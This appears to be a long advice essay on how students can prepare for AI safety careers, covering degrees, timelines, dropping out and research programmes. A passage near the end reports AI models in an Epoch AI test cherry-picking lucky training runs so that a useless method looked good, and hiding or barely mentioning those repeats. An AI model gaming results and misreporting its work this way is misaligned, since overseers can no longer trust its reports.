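# How high school and undergraduate students can prepare for AI safety work

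## What AI safety work involves and where students can start

People who work on AI safety try to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Technical researchers and engineers study how AI systems behave and look for ways to stop them from doing damage. Policy specialists work on the laws, standards and international agreements that govern how companies build and release these systems. Generalists run the projects, hiring, events and communications that the other two groups depend on. Employers in the field include AI companies, universities, think tanks, government bodies and nonprofits.

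Advice about joining the field often refers to career capital and timelines. Career capital means the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make a person more useful or employable later. Timelines are estimates of when AI will be able to do most of the work people now do, including AI research. An adviser who expects that within three years sees little use in a four-year qualification and tells students to contribute now. Advisers who expect it in fifteen years, or who doubt that a beginner can achieve much in three, put more weight on abilities that take years to build.

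### The main kinds of work

Most technical researchers experiment on existing AI models. A typical task is to design a test of whether a model will deceive its users, write code to run the test many times, and interpret the results. In *AI safety technical research*, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours recommends that beginners learn Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability, followed by deep learning (the training of large neural networks). Advanced mathematics courses at school already cover some of this. A smaller group of researchers proves theorems about how future systems might behave. For this theoretical work, 80,000 Hours suggests considering whether the person could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

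Policy work often starts from a question that officials cannot answer alone, such as what tests a company should have to run before it releases a model. A researcher might compare several possible rules, then summarise the findings in a short memo for a legislator's office. In *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, describes the ideal policy lead as someone who can, among other things, turn technical research into clear briefings. No single degree leads into the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* ranks research experience above every other qualification, and counts coursework and independent projects towards it. First jobs may have little to do with AI. An intern in the US Congress, for example, won't get to specialise in AI risk, as *The US AI policy landscape* points out, but will learn how the institution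 works.

Generalist roles are the least familiar to students. A programme manager might design a three-month fellowship, recruit mentors, select applicants and evaluate the results. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers are much harder to find than researchers, because fewer people want the job. But the worst shortages in 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* are of senior people who have already helped an organisation grow, so the demand doesn't mean there are many openings for students. Students first need a record of running projects successfully. Knowledge of AI safety comes next, because someone who manages a budget or a hiring round has to understand what the organisation is trying to achieve.

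### The steps most advisers share

Advisers disagree about degrees and research, but much less about how to start. Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, described what they agree on in a May 2026 guide, drawing on conversations with hundreds of people who wanted to enter the field.

The guide begins with a couple of dozen hours of core reading and listening, which takes about seven weeks at half an hour a day. By Beard's standard, newcomers have basic knowledge when a professional can talk with them for 30 minutes and come away thinking that they understand the core problems and a few potential solutions. They should also have a loosely held view on how fast AI may progress, which problems are therefore most pressing, and which organisations have a sensible plan. Most jobs do not require deep technical knowledge. It is often enough to know what a transformer is (the neural-network design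 behind today's language models) and why it matters, without knowing how to build one.

During or after the reading, students can test their fit with small projects that each take a weekend or a few evenings. They might try a free technical course, write a blog post about a think-tank report, build a page of useful data or host an event. Getting bored is also evidence about whether the work suits them. Beard also urges people to talk to those already doing the work, arguing that half an hour over coffee can teach more than a month of private study. Students can reach them through meetups, friends of friends or short cold emails.

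The remaining step is to publish. *Survey results* (80,000 Hours, 2025) summarises responses from 38 people running leading AI safety organisations. They strongly urged applicants to put work in public, such as projects, blog posts, comments, videos or software, because it shows employers that the person is capable, energetic and reasonable. 80,000 Hours does not report how many of the 38 said so, and what employers say they want may differ from whom they hire. The respondents also said they struggle to find certain people, including Mandarin speakers, which a 14-year-old can take into account when choosing school subjects.

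The evidence that these steps work is limited. Almost everyone Beard has advised who found AI safety work followed them, but there is no matching count of people who followed them and did not find such work. Much of the agreement among advisers also comes from one organisation, whose guides repeat each other. A better reason to try the steps is that they require little and a student can stop at any point.

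Beard is writing for people who want a job soon, and thinks that efficient, driven people from many backgrounds could make the switch within three months. A 16-year-old has no such job to go to, so advice on dividing up applications or moving to San Francisco, London or Washington can wait. Younger students can read more slowly, and should favor ideas that will outlast this year's models. Small tests are, if anything, easier for them because they don't depend on the results for income. They should take more care with publishing, because their posts will be several years old by the time an employer searches for them. Beard has warned people who hope to become political staffers or join think tanks to be thoughtful about how they appear online. Students can still get the feedback that makes publishing useful by showing a piece to a teacher and two friends first, or by posting it without their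 full name.

### Advice for people still at school

In *High school advice*, a thread on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, someone asked what high school students who find the site should do. The most emphatic reply came from a user who had found the forum at that age and whose one lesson from it was to try things, such as taking an internship, entering a competition or emailing an academic about a paper. The user argued that people need evidence because they are bad at predicting what they will enjoy or excel at, and that they have more time to gather it at school than they will as adults.

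Lawsen takes much the same view in *Alex Lawsen on his advice for students* (Harris and Lawsen, 2022). Lawsen, who taught mathematics and physics to sixth-formers before becoming an adviser at 80,000 Hours, thinks that students tend to specialise too early. Lawsen says that a student who succeeds at everything has not tried enough things, and that entering a physics olympiad and failing badly is a good sign. But trying things only helps students who pay attention to the result. Another LessWrong user went into robotics early in college and hated most of it, but was so set on being disciplined that they took a long time to notice.

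The two sources disagree about contact with adults. A high school student in the LessWrong thread called it a great mistake to have assumed that age would get in the way, since most people in the community do not care how old anyone is, and recommended the community's chat servers. Lawsen notes that the wider community around 80,000 Hours is mostly adults, which makes it somewhat risky and probably a bit dull for a 14-year-old, and would rather see teenagers read a book with friends and argue about it. Both can be right. Anyone of any age can email a researcher one good question about a paper, but a parent or teacher should know about private chats, calls and meetings with adults.

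The same student thinks school is mostly a waste of time, but greatly enjoys it as a place to relax and see friends. Another user in the thread argues for grades, having put about 15% effort into classes and thinking that 25% would probably have earned a perfect average, which would have been useful later. Lawsen also sees grades as a way to get into good universities, and is relaxed about a student doing the bare minimum in a subject that leads nowhere, provided the student has checked that this is true. One dissenter wished they had left school at 15 or 16 through an equivalency exam, and added that for every piece of good advice, somebody needs to hear the opposite. Staying in school and keeping grades up looks better for a student drawn to research, because most people who lead technical research teams have doctorates and some policy research posts require an advanced degree.

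The same high school student who urged others in the thread to make contact also warned them about groupthink on the forum, which can skew a young person's outlook without their noticing. Another user argued that learning to take strange arguments seriously makes a person more open to bad ideas as well as good ones. One remedy is to read opposing arguments early. 80,000 Hours publishes what it considers the best arguments against treating AI as a pressing problem, and the core reading should include learning at least two of them well enough to state them.

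Some of Lawsen's advice is dated. In February 2022, Lawsen reasonably told students that programming would stay useful for years, while admitting that such forecasts are hard. 80,000 Hours now describes AI agents as capable of expert-level software engineering. Technical researchers still have to read code and judge whether an experiment measures what it should, so learning to program is still worthwhile for students who want to do technical research. Writing code quickly probably matters less now.

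### Programmes open to under-18s

Leaf (2026) runs online courses for 15- to 19-year-olds, including "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI". A course takes five weeks at about five hours a week, according to *2026 impact opportunities for pre-college students*. *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* records 3,901 applicants for 368 places, with about 40% of participants paying nothing. All applicants, including those who are rejected, can work through a course alone, and 657 people finished one that way last winter.

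Non-Trivial, which now shares a parent organisation with Leaf, is free and more demanding. Students begin with an introduction to research in the spring, and the strongest go on to individually mentored projects in the summer. *Help us find and support the world's most talented*, the organisers' account of 2026, reports that the spring stage accepted 532 of 3,823 applicants and the summer stage had 137 fellows. Scholarships360's *Non-Trivial Fellowship*, a third-party listing, gives the age range as 14 to 20 and the next deadline as January 4, 2027. Applicants should confirm both with Non-Trivial.

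The Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR) is a ten-day residential camp for mathematically talented students aged 16 to 21, with tuition and board covered. According to its *FAQs*, the minimum age is firm, and PAIR planned for about 30 students at its 2026 camp, held in Somerset, England, in late August. Applications closed on January 12, according to *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*, so students hoping to attend in 2027 can look for the new deadline over the winter holidays.

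Leaf and Non-Trivial point to former students who have published papers, won olympiad medals and joined AI safety organisations. The selection effect is strong, so these results may come from who joined and not from what the programmes did. Even before the first seminar, Leaf's winter students averaged the 91st percentile of adults on its entrance puzzles. Of those students, 82.5% said that their views on the world's most pressing problems had shifted. Leaf presents this as a success, and it may be one, but it could also be a sign of the groupthink warned about on LessWrong. A student can reasonably ask a course leader which readings argue the other side.

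### One term at three hours a week

A 16-year-old in an English sixth form might study mathematics, history and economics and have never programmed. Three hours a week over a twelve-week spring term, perhaps two on Sunday and one on a weekday evening, would give this student 36 hours.

| Weeks | Hours | What the student does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 12 | Reads half of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, which Lawsen recommends for this age, and a few of 80,000 Hours' essential readings; explains one idea a week to a friend |
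| 5–6 | 6 | Tests technical work: learns enough Python to analyse a small experiment |
| 7 | 3 | Tests policy work: writes a 500-word reply to a think-tank report |
| 8 | 3 | Tests generalist work: organises and chairs a lunchtime discussion of one chapter |
| 9 | 3 | Writes to three people in the field, each with one specific question |
| 10–11 | 6 | Improves the best piece of work, with comments from a teacher |
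| 12 | 3 | Shares it, attempts the 30-minute conversation and decides what to do next |

The experiment in weeks 5 and 6 can be simple. The student asks a chatbot twenty factual questions, then asks them again in fresh chats, this time adding "I think the answer is..." followed by a wrong answer. The student records the forty answers in a spreadsheet and uses a few lines of Python to count how many correct answers became wrong. If 18 were right the first time and 13 of those stayed right, the false hint may have changed five. Twenty questions are too few to show much about the chatbot. If the chatbot doesn't change any answers, the student faces an everyday problem in safety work, which is designing a test hard enough to show a difference.

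If the student found the Python evenings tedious but rewrote the policy reply twice without being asked, weeks 10 and 11 go to the reply, as does most of the following term. Trying technical work again in the summer holidays makes sense, because six hours is too short a trial to rule it out for good and enjoyment often comes only with some skill. In a week with mock exams, the student skips the planned three hours. The plan covers only about half of Beard's core reading, and the Easter holidays are long enough for the rest.

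## The case for broad foundations and finishing a degree

Advisers who favour broad foundations think most undergraduates aren't ready to choose a career to spend ten years on. A weekend project isn't enough to show them which one, though it can show them that they dislike programming. These advisers also say that the skills the field needs keep changing. Lawsen's 2022 advice on programming, for example, is already out of date. Statistics, clear writing and experience of managing people stay useful even if the student or the field changes direction, and university is a convenient place to acquire them.

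Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, holds a version of this view. The organization's *College advice*, which he first published in 2017, recommends that new students explore several promising careers and build career capital useful in any of them, unless one option already looks clearly best. Todd also argues that people often come to enjoy work they did not start out passionate about, citing Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford and was most interested in continuing as a philosopher. She went into evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, then moved to AI policy and eventually led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Few people could have planned that route at 18, though one success story is weak evidence of how often such moves work.

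### Choosing a subject

80,000 Hours suggests that students take the most fundamental quantitative subject they can do well in. It ranks mathematics first, then economics, computer science, physics and engineering, with political science, chemistry and biology roughly tied after them. A subject is fundamental in this sense if its graduates can move into many others. Economists can move into the rest of the social sciences more easily than other social scientists can move into economics, and people trained in applied mathematics can move into almost any field that uses numbers. Petroleum engineers earn more than most graduates, but their prospects depend on one industry.

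Pay is another reason for the order, since graduates in applied, quantitative subjects earn the most even after researchers adjust for differences in intelligence. 80,000 Hours treats earnings as a rough sign of how many options a subject opens. Mathematics and statistics are also hard to learn alone, because each topic depends on the last and beginners need someone to correct them, while a graduate can learn more history by reading in their spare time.

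The guide favors a quantitative major with a minor that demands good writing, such as mathematics with philosophy, because few people can both follow a technical argument and explain it. BlueDot looks for a similar mix of skills in a policy lead. In England, where most degrees cover one subject, a mathematics student can get the same practice by writing for the student newspaper or drafting policy memos.

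Personal fit can override the whole list. A student who would be mediocre at mathematics and great at political science should study political science, because they will probably get better grades, work faster and enjoy it more. A sixth-former who can't decide between two subjects can spend a fortnight on a free online course in each and see which problem sheet they finish. 80,000 Hours calls its advice tentative and says it has not researched the area in depth, so students shouldn't choose a subject based on a small difference in rank.

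One contributor to the LessWrong thread *High school advice* loved mathematics and theoretical physics, but chose universities with good AI programmes and turned down honours mathematics courses to reach machine learning research sooner. Before the end of the first year, the student was miserable, thought the courses were dumb, and had little in common with classmates, who were mostly practical people. The student begged to rejoin honours mathematics, and the department agreed. They later co-founded the college's AI safety club. The student thought the original plan would probably have been close to perfect for a more practical person, so the story doesn't show that foundations are better than specialisation for everyone.

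### Whether the subject advice survives 2026

AI has since become very good at the subjects near the top of the list. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In May 2026 an AI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In September an AI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow, and in October OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems.

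*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, about 85% of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of continuing in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them replied before OpenAI's October release.

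The three MIT researchers call the survey an informal temperature check. They sent it out through colleagues and departmental email lists, and it spread by word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to respond. The 69.9% also includes both people whose chances fell slightly and people who have given up. Even so, it is a large share of the people an undergraduate mathematician would hope to join.

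The question was only about academic careers, though. Some respondents feared that universities would cut posts and funding because AI could do the research more cheaply, which matters less to an undergraduate who doesn't want to be a professor. Others feared that AI would solve their problem before they did, that the work would stop being enjoyable, or that mathematicians would lose their deep understanding of the subject. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* distinguishes the threat to careers from the threat to the subject, since AI could disrupt faculty posts and journals while leaving the purpose of mathematics intact, or the reverse.

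In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) are optimistic about careers outside universities for people with mathematics doctorates. They note that such people have historically found good jobs there because of their analytical skills, expect employers to keep needing those skills, and name AI safety as a promising area of work. Both are in MIT's mathematics department and have an interest in students continuing to enrol, and they concede that nobody can make a meaningful long-term prediction. One of the survey's respondents was already considering a move into AI safety if they became worried enough about the risk and believed they could make a difference.

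A more direct threat to mathematics as training is that students stop doing it themselves. One respondent to Brandenberger and colleagues sometimes has AI explain a proof step by step, and finds it harder each time to go back to working through proofs alone. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) defends independent work as a tested way to gain technical proficiency, even if AI comes to prove most theorems. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) recommends that students set aside time for it and make a habit of explaining what they learn to other people. A first-year could work on each problem sheet for two hours before asking a chatbot to find the mistakes.

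A philosophy minor is also worth little to someone who has a model write the essays. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon surveyed American undergraduates for *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (2026), and 92% agreed that using AI harms writing. In the Dartmouth College part of the survey, 84% said that AI was changing rather than eliminating jobs in their intended field, but most of these students have not yet worked in those fields.

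The 2017 ranking is still good advice on training but much weaker advice on jobs. Its earnings evidence comes from people who graduated before AI could program, which weakens the case for computer science especially. Statistics and mathematical reasoning remain useful to anyone who has to judge whether an AI experiment shows a real effect. Students drawn to theoretical safety research face the most uncertainty, because AI can now do much of the proving. They would have to contribute by choosing theorems that help explain real systems, and Etingof and Gerovitch acknowledge that AI may eventually become better at choosing questions too.

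### Planning for more than one timeline

Todd has updated the general argument since 2017. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, he described three ways AI could develop. In the fastest scenario, AI companies automate their own research within a couple of years, and AI can do almost any computer-based job by around 2030 or slightly earlier. In the medium scenario, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

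Todd thinks younger people should usually plan for the medium scenario, with more urgency than they would have needed a decade ago, while people with established careers can concentrate on the shortest. Some people argue that everyone should plan for the shortest scenario, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's help would count for most. Todd replies that a student who has just started university may not have graduated by then and can do little. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help ten or a hundred times as much as a new graduate.

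The ten-year comparison overstates the case. Someone who starts university in 2027 will graduate in 2030 or 2031, and will have worked for only a few years if the medium scenario comes true. Waiting still has a benefit, but for most students it is less than tenfold.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the decision to leave or finish university then depends on timelines. Suppose an untrained student can give 1 unit of help now, and that this is worth 3 units in the short scenario because so few people are prepared. If AI takes longer, suppose a student who left ends up giving 2 units and one who finished gives 5. If the enrolled student does nothing useful before graduating, leaving has the higher expected value when the chance of the short scenario is above 50%. If the student stays and does some AI safety work on the side, giving half as much help in the short scenario as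 one who left, that threshold rises to about 67%. Todd quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic's estimate of a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. For a student who accepts this as the chance of the short scenario, 60% falls between the two thresholds, so the decision would depend on how much they could do on the side.

Todd also suggests looking for skills that AI can't fully take over, that become more useful alongside it, that society could use far more of, and that other people can't learn quickly. Reviewing code is one example, because AI agents now produce more of it than engineers can check. In a July interview, SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), Todd advised people to keep moving to whichever bottleneck AI can't yet clear, which favours those who learn quickly. Todd doesn't recommend retraining as a plumber for a student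 who could do well-paid office work. Qureshi reports that Todd expects the pay gap to take a long time to close, and makes an exception for people who were already undecided between college and a trade.

### Leaving university

80,000 Hours thinks college is a great investment on average, even after accounting for lost wages and the fact that more able people are more likely to go. It makes exceptions for people who would probably drop out anyway, who have found a better way to build career capital, or who have an urgent chance to do good. Even then, it usually recommends starting the degree, pursuing the alternative on the side, and leaving if the alternative takes off, with the right to return if possible. It notes that Bill Gates and many other famous dropouts did this. Their results are a poor guide to the average, but the recommendation doesn't depend on them because students give up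 the degree only after seeing that the alternative works.

Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who was active in the university's AI safety club, asks friends who are thinking of leaving, "Drop out to do what?" Jurković is enthusiastic if they would be leaving for a full-time job in AI safety, but hesitates if they plan to study alone and look for work, because an enrolled student can keep applying for jobs and mentored research programmes without a gap on their CV. By Jurković's count, around ten students in Boston have dropped out or taken leave because of AI over three years.

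A student can get most of the freedom of leaving school from a long summer or a leave of absence, and still have a place to go back to. This answers a reasonable objection to the test, which is that it demands a finished plan. Few students have a firm offer to compare with staying, and time away may be their first chance to decide for themselves what to work on.

Alice Blair, the best-known student to drop out over AI risk, enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared AI might kill everyone before she graduated. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has no plans to return, Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. Landymore doesn't report whether Blair had the job before she decided to leave, which is what another student would most need to know. The article also quotes Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and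 critic of the industry, who considered it extremely unlikely that human-level AI would arrive within five years. A student who leaves because of a shorter forecast is betting heavily that skeptics like Marcus are wrong.

In 2026, a Georgia Tech undergraduate who had finished one year publicly set out the arguments for and against leaving. The student's reasons for leaving included short timelines, disappointing courses, the time that classes took from AI safety projects, and living in Atlanta when much of the field meets in Berkeley and Washington. The student also made the good point that staying would mean pursuing a degree at 10% effort, because their effort had already fallen from about 65% of their maximum to 40% and they were about to take only one class.

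On the other side, the student had not yet taken any very challenging courses, worried about being too immature to contribute to a hard problem, and described their own belief in short timelines as "pretty unprincipled". They had no concrete plan beyond some kind of generalist work. By Jurković's test, that favors staying enrolled until an offer arrives. The student intended to decide by the end of 2026.

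Another student, a 19-year-old studying mathematics in Europe, asked LessWrong *Should i drop uni, because of AI?* and planned to learn a trade. Someone who had left a master's programme because of AI advised against dropping out. They did not regret leaving, but they already had a bachelor's degree and had not left to improve their own life. They warned that AI might arrive much later than the student feared, and might automate physical work soon after office work. Another commenter noted that if civilisation collapsed in two or three years, leaving would gain the student little, so the student should decide based on the futures in which a degree matters. That argument is persuasive for a student thinking mainly about their own prospects, but weaker for one who has been offered a job reducing the risk, because that work might matter most if there is so little time.

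A degree may also become more useful in hiring. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development?*, Kuperman (2025) asked whether to abandon a computer science degree. The first person to reply said they would discourage almost anyone from leaving without an excellent alternative. They suspected that AI would help weak applicants do well on work tests, so employers would rely more on degrees to tell people apart. Nobody in the exchange offered data. By the same reasoning, AI could also help weak applicants produce the blog posts and code that AI safety employers say they want to see. A student with both a degree and public work is less exposed if either one loses value.

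### Options between staying and leaving

The smallest change is switching to an easier degree. One reader suggested that the Georgia Tech student switch to mathematics or economics, guessing that someone so able could earn good grades there on about 15 hours a week. The reader saw the degree as insurance in case AI takes longer than expected, but admitted to having loved college and doubting short timelines. Some students would find mathematics harder than the engineering course they wanted to leave. Jurković designed a major at Harvard to leave more time for AI safety research, and later regretted missing some advanced statistics.

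Students who haven't started their degree can defer for a year. 80,000 Hours recommends seriously considering a gap year and working for part of it, and says people rarely regret taking one. Students already enrolled can ask for a leave of absence. Before agreeing to one, they should get written answers on how long they can stay away, whether they must reapply, and what happens to their scholarship, housing and loans.

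For international students, the decision to finish a degree may depend on their visa. Jurković would probably have left Harvard by the third year, but needed the degree to stay in the United States. American student visas generally require full-time study, so taking one class a term is rarely possible, and students on leave usually have to leave the country. International students should speak to their university's international office before changing their enrollment.

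Money matters as much for students whose families can't support them. A student who leaves for a programme with a three-month stipend needs another way to pay rent when it ends. If the degree costs too much, a cheaper university may be a better solution than leaving. 80,000 Hours cites an American study in which students who turned down elite universities earned as much as those who accepted. The exception was low-income students, who earned more if they went, so they should ask about financial aid before refusing a place.

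Suppose a second-year student in Manchester is offered a paid three-month research placement starting in February. The student could ask to suspend their studies for a year, keep enough savings to cover the months after the placement, and apply for jobs while it runs. If a permanent job follows, they can decide then whether to give up the degree. If not, they return to the course a year late with some research experience. If the university refuses the suspension, the student can ask to start the placement in June instead.

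## The case for specialising early through research

Students who stay enrolled still have to decide how much time to give their courses. Nikola Jurković, who advised friends not to leave university without a job lined up, spent as little time as possible on courses and the rest on AI safety. Jurković arrived at Harvard expecting human-level AI (often called AGI) in about 20 years, but by the final year that estimate had fallen to three years.

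The case for broad foundations assumes a long career, in which students have decades to use what they learn in hard courses. Jurković argues that this case weakens if a career may last less than ten years, because each hard course then takes a noticeable share of the remaining working time.

### What a course costs

A course that takes 15 hours a week for 14 weeks uses 210 hours, about a tenth of a 2,000-hour working year. To make up for that time, the course has to make the remaining hours more productive by a fraction equal to 210 divided by the number of those hours.

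| Length of career | Total hours | Share the course takes | Gain in later output needed to break even | The same gain in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 80,000 | 0.26% | 0.26% | about 1 minute |
| 5 years | 10,000 | 2.1% | 2.1% | about 10 minutes |
| 1 year | 2,000 | 10.5% | 11.7% | about 56 minutes |

Almost any decent course saves a researcher a minute a day. A statistics course could easily save ten minutes, but an operating systems course might not.

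The table assumes that an hour of a student's time is worth as much as an hour of their later work, which is rarely true of a beginner. If it is worth a quarter as much, the course uses the equivalent of about 53 hours of later work, and the gain needed in a five-year career falls to about 0.5%. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* quotes Jurković telling Forbes that, if AI is about to automate your career, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". This is true only for someone who could already do useful work full-time.

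However, research also trains the student. If 210 hours on a project would raise the same student's later output by 3%, the course has to raise it by about 3.5% to be the better choice. The extra half a percentage point makes up for the lost research hours. For most undergraduates, then, whether they would learn more from a course or a project matters more than the length of their career.

### What Jurković cut and kept

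Jurković considered courses on operating systems and theoretical statistics, but decided against time-consuming courses unless they were obviously useful, like linear algebra and introductory statistics. Jurković spent the time saved on research supervised by graduate students, part-time AI safety jobs and organising other students.

Jurković ruled out computer science and statistics degrees because both had too many demanding requirements. Jurković thinks the self-designed major saved hundreds of hours, or between one and four courses of the size above. Few universities allow self-designed majors. Jurković's second choice would probably have been applied mathematics, which looks respectable on a CV and leaves some time free.

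Stephen Casper, whom Effective Thesis interviewed as a doctoral student in AI safety at MIT, similarly advised undergraduates some years ago to choose whichever major required the fewest courses they didn't want, and not to aim for straight As. Casper had once hoped to manage hard courses, top grades and good research at once, but didn't succeed. Casper's statistics major caused no trouble later, even for a doctorate in computer science.

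Jurković now thinks the cuts went slightly too far, because the work that followed sometimes calls for more advanced statistics. One reader of Jurković's account disagreed more fundamentally, arguing that if a person's contribution will come mostly from one or two exceptional ideas, it could make sense to spend half their time on obscure theory, even in a short career. That may be right for a few very strong theorists, but it is hard to know at 19 whether you are one.

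### How short a career to expect

Forecast timelines shortened sharply in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

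The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

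Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly AI so capable that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their largest single reason was METR's report, so the two aren't independent evidence.

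In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that AI must be speeding up researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two, perhaps ten, because they still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Other forecasters expect slower progress. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Someone who graduates in 2030 would have about ten years of work before then, so Jurković's argument still has some force for students who agree with Erdil.

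Forecasts can also change by a year or more before a student finishes a degree. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In February, Jurković expected AGI around the end of 2029, but by a November edit to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he expected it around the end of 2027. It makes sense for students to let forecasts influence next term's courses, which are easy to change, but to be more hesitant about letting them decide the whole degree.

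The case for learning research also weakens if timelines are very short. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurković (2026) now favours work that could be useful within 6 to 12 months. For people without technical skills, that mostly means pressing AI companies or California's government to slow or pause development. Technical people could measure AI progress or investigate incidents, and some could continue working on alignment. A first-year student who accepts this view has little reason to begin a two-year research apprenticeship. Early specialisation makes most sense for someone who expects roughly three to ten years of useful work.

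### What AI still does badly

Students choosing what to learn can also look at where AI agents fail. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method made training slower, so Epoch compared scores after similar running times. On that basis, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

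Both models made a useless method look good by repeating nearly identical training runs until they got a good result by chance. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still didn't match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents did well on the parts of research where success is easy to verify. Given the research questions from two unpublished papers, they completed all the engineering without human help, but those papers' authors rejected the results.

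A beginner who knows enough statistics to tell a real improvement from a lucky run is therefore useful now. Owen and Bye also point out that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have, so AI may no longer be bad at this by the time a current first-year graduates.

### Getting research experience as an undergraduate

Experiments on AI models require less mathematics than many beginners expect. *ML Safety Research Advice* (2024), by Gabriel Mukobi (writing as Gabe M), lists basic probability, partial derivatives, the chain rule, and a few matrix operations. It suggests about 12 hours of introductory material on neural networks for people who already know some coding, calculus and linear algebra. After one or two courses, students should start small projects, because it is easy to keep taking classes instead. Mukobi's list looks short on statistics today, given how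 AI agents now mislead the people who check them.

The easiest place to start is a required course project. Casper suggested using these to try out research ideas, because the student has to hand in something anyway. In a statistics course, a student could run the test of whether a false hint changes a chatbot's answers on 500 questions instead of twenty, and measure how much the result varies between identical runs. British students, who often have fewer optional courses to drop, can use a final-year dissertation in the same way. Durham AI Safety's *AI safety project support* lists open problems for student projects and sources of free advice and mentoring.

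The next step is to find someone to learn from. Doctoral students do most of the hands-on research in a university group and often have more time than their supervisors. Code to PhD's *Demystifying CS Research Experiences* also recommends new professors, who tend to be keen to collaborate. A student who has enjoyed a professor's course can go to office hours, say so, and ask who might need help. The student can also ask to attend a group's meetings, where newcomers aren't expected to follow everything, and see how the supervisor treats people before agreeing to work there.

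If the student doesn't know anyone, a short email is enough. It should show that the student has read something the researcher wrote, and ask for one thing. For example:

> I'm a second-year statistics student. I reran the first experiment in your paper on false hints with a newer model, and the effect fell from 21% to 8%. Could that be because I changed the prompt format? I've linked my code and a one-page summary below. If you could use help with this next term, I have eight hours a week.

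A doctoral student can answer that kind of email in two minutes. Code to PhD advises using AI to edit the email rather than write the whole thing, and not faking enthusiasm. Well-known researchers rarely reply, and *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers not to take it personally when someone is too busy to respond. Writing to six junior researchers about their own work is a better use of an afternoon than writing one long letter to a famous professor.

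Beginners should usually join a project that someone else has designed. Casper thought the best mentor was someone already working on the project, though such offers were rare. He also thought students could learn plenty from research outside AI safety. AI agents now write so much of the code that an offer to program is probably less useful to a busy doctoral student than it was in 2024. An offer to read 200 of a model's answers by hand, or to check whether a result holds up when repeated, may be more useful.

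Casper told students to start planning in November for the following summer. A student who starts in December can still write to people before the holidays, but after exams in May is too late for most formal programmes. International students in the United States should check eligibility first, because most American summer research programmes for undergraduates are meant for citizens, and those that make exceptions may not pay.

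Finally, the student should finish something and make it public. Mukobi recommended submitting to workshops at the large machine learning conferences. These workshops review papers less strictly than the conferences do and usually let people submit the same work elsewhere later. Casper suggested reading deeply on one topic and writing a survey of it. Writing a survey is still a good way to learn, but it impresses people less now that a chatbot can draft one overnight. A four-page report of a failed experiment, with the data and an honest account of what went wrong, is harder to fake than a survey.

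### SPAR and the odds of getting in

Students who can't find a supervisor nearby can apply to a mentored research programme. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is part-time and remote, and pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for three months. In its spring 2026 call, SPAR offered more than 130 projects in AI safety, policy, security and biosecurity. The mentors came from organisations such as Google DeepMind, the think tank RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute. Undergraduates could apply without research experience, though some projects required particular skills.

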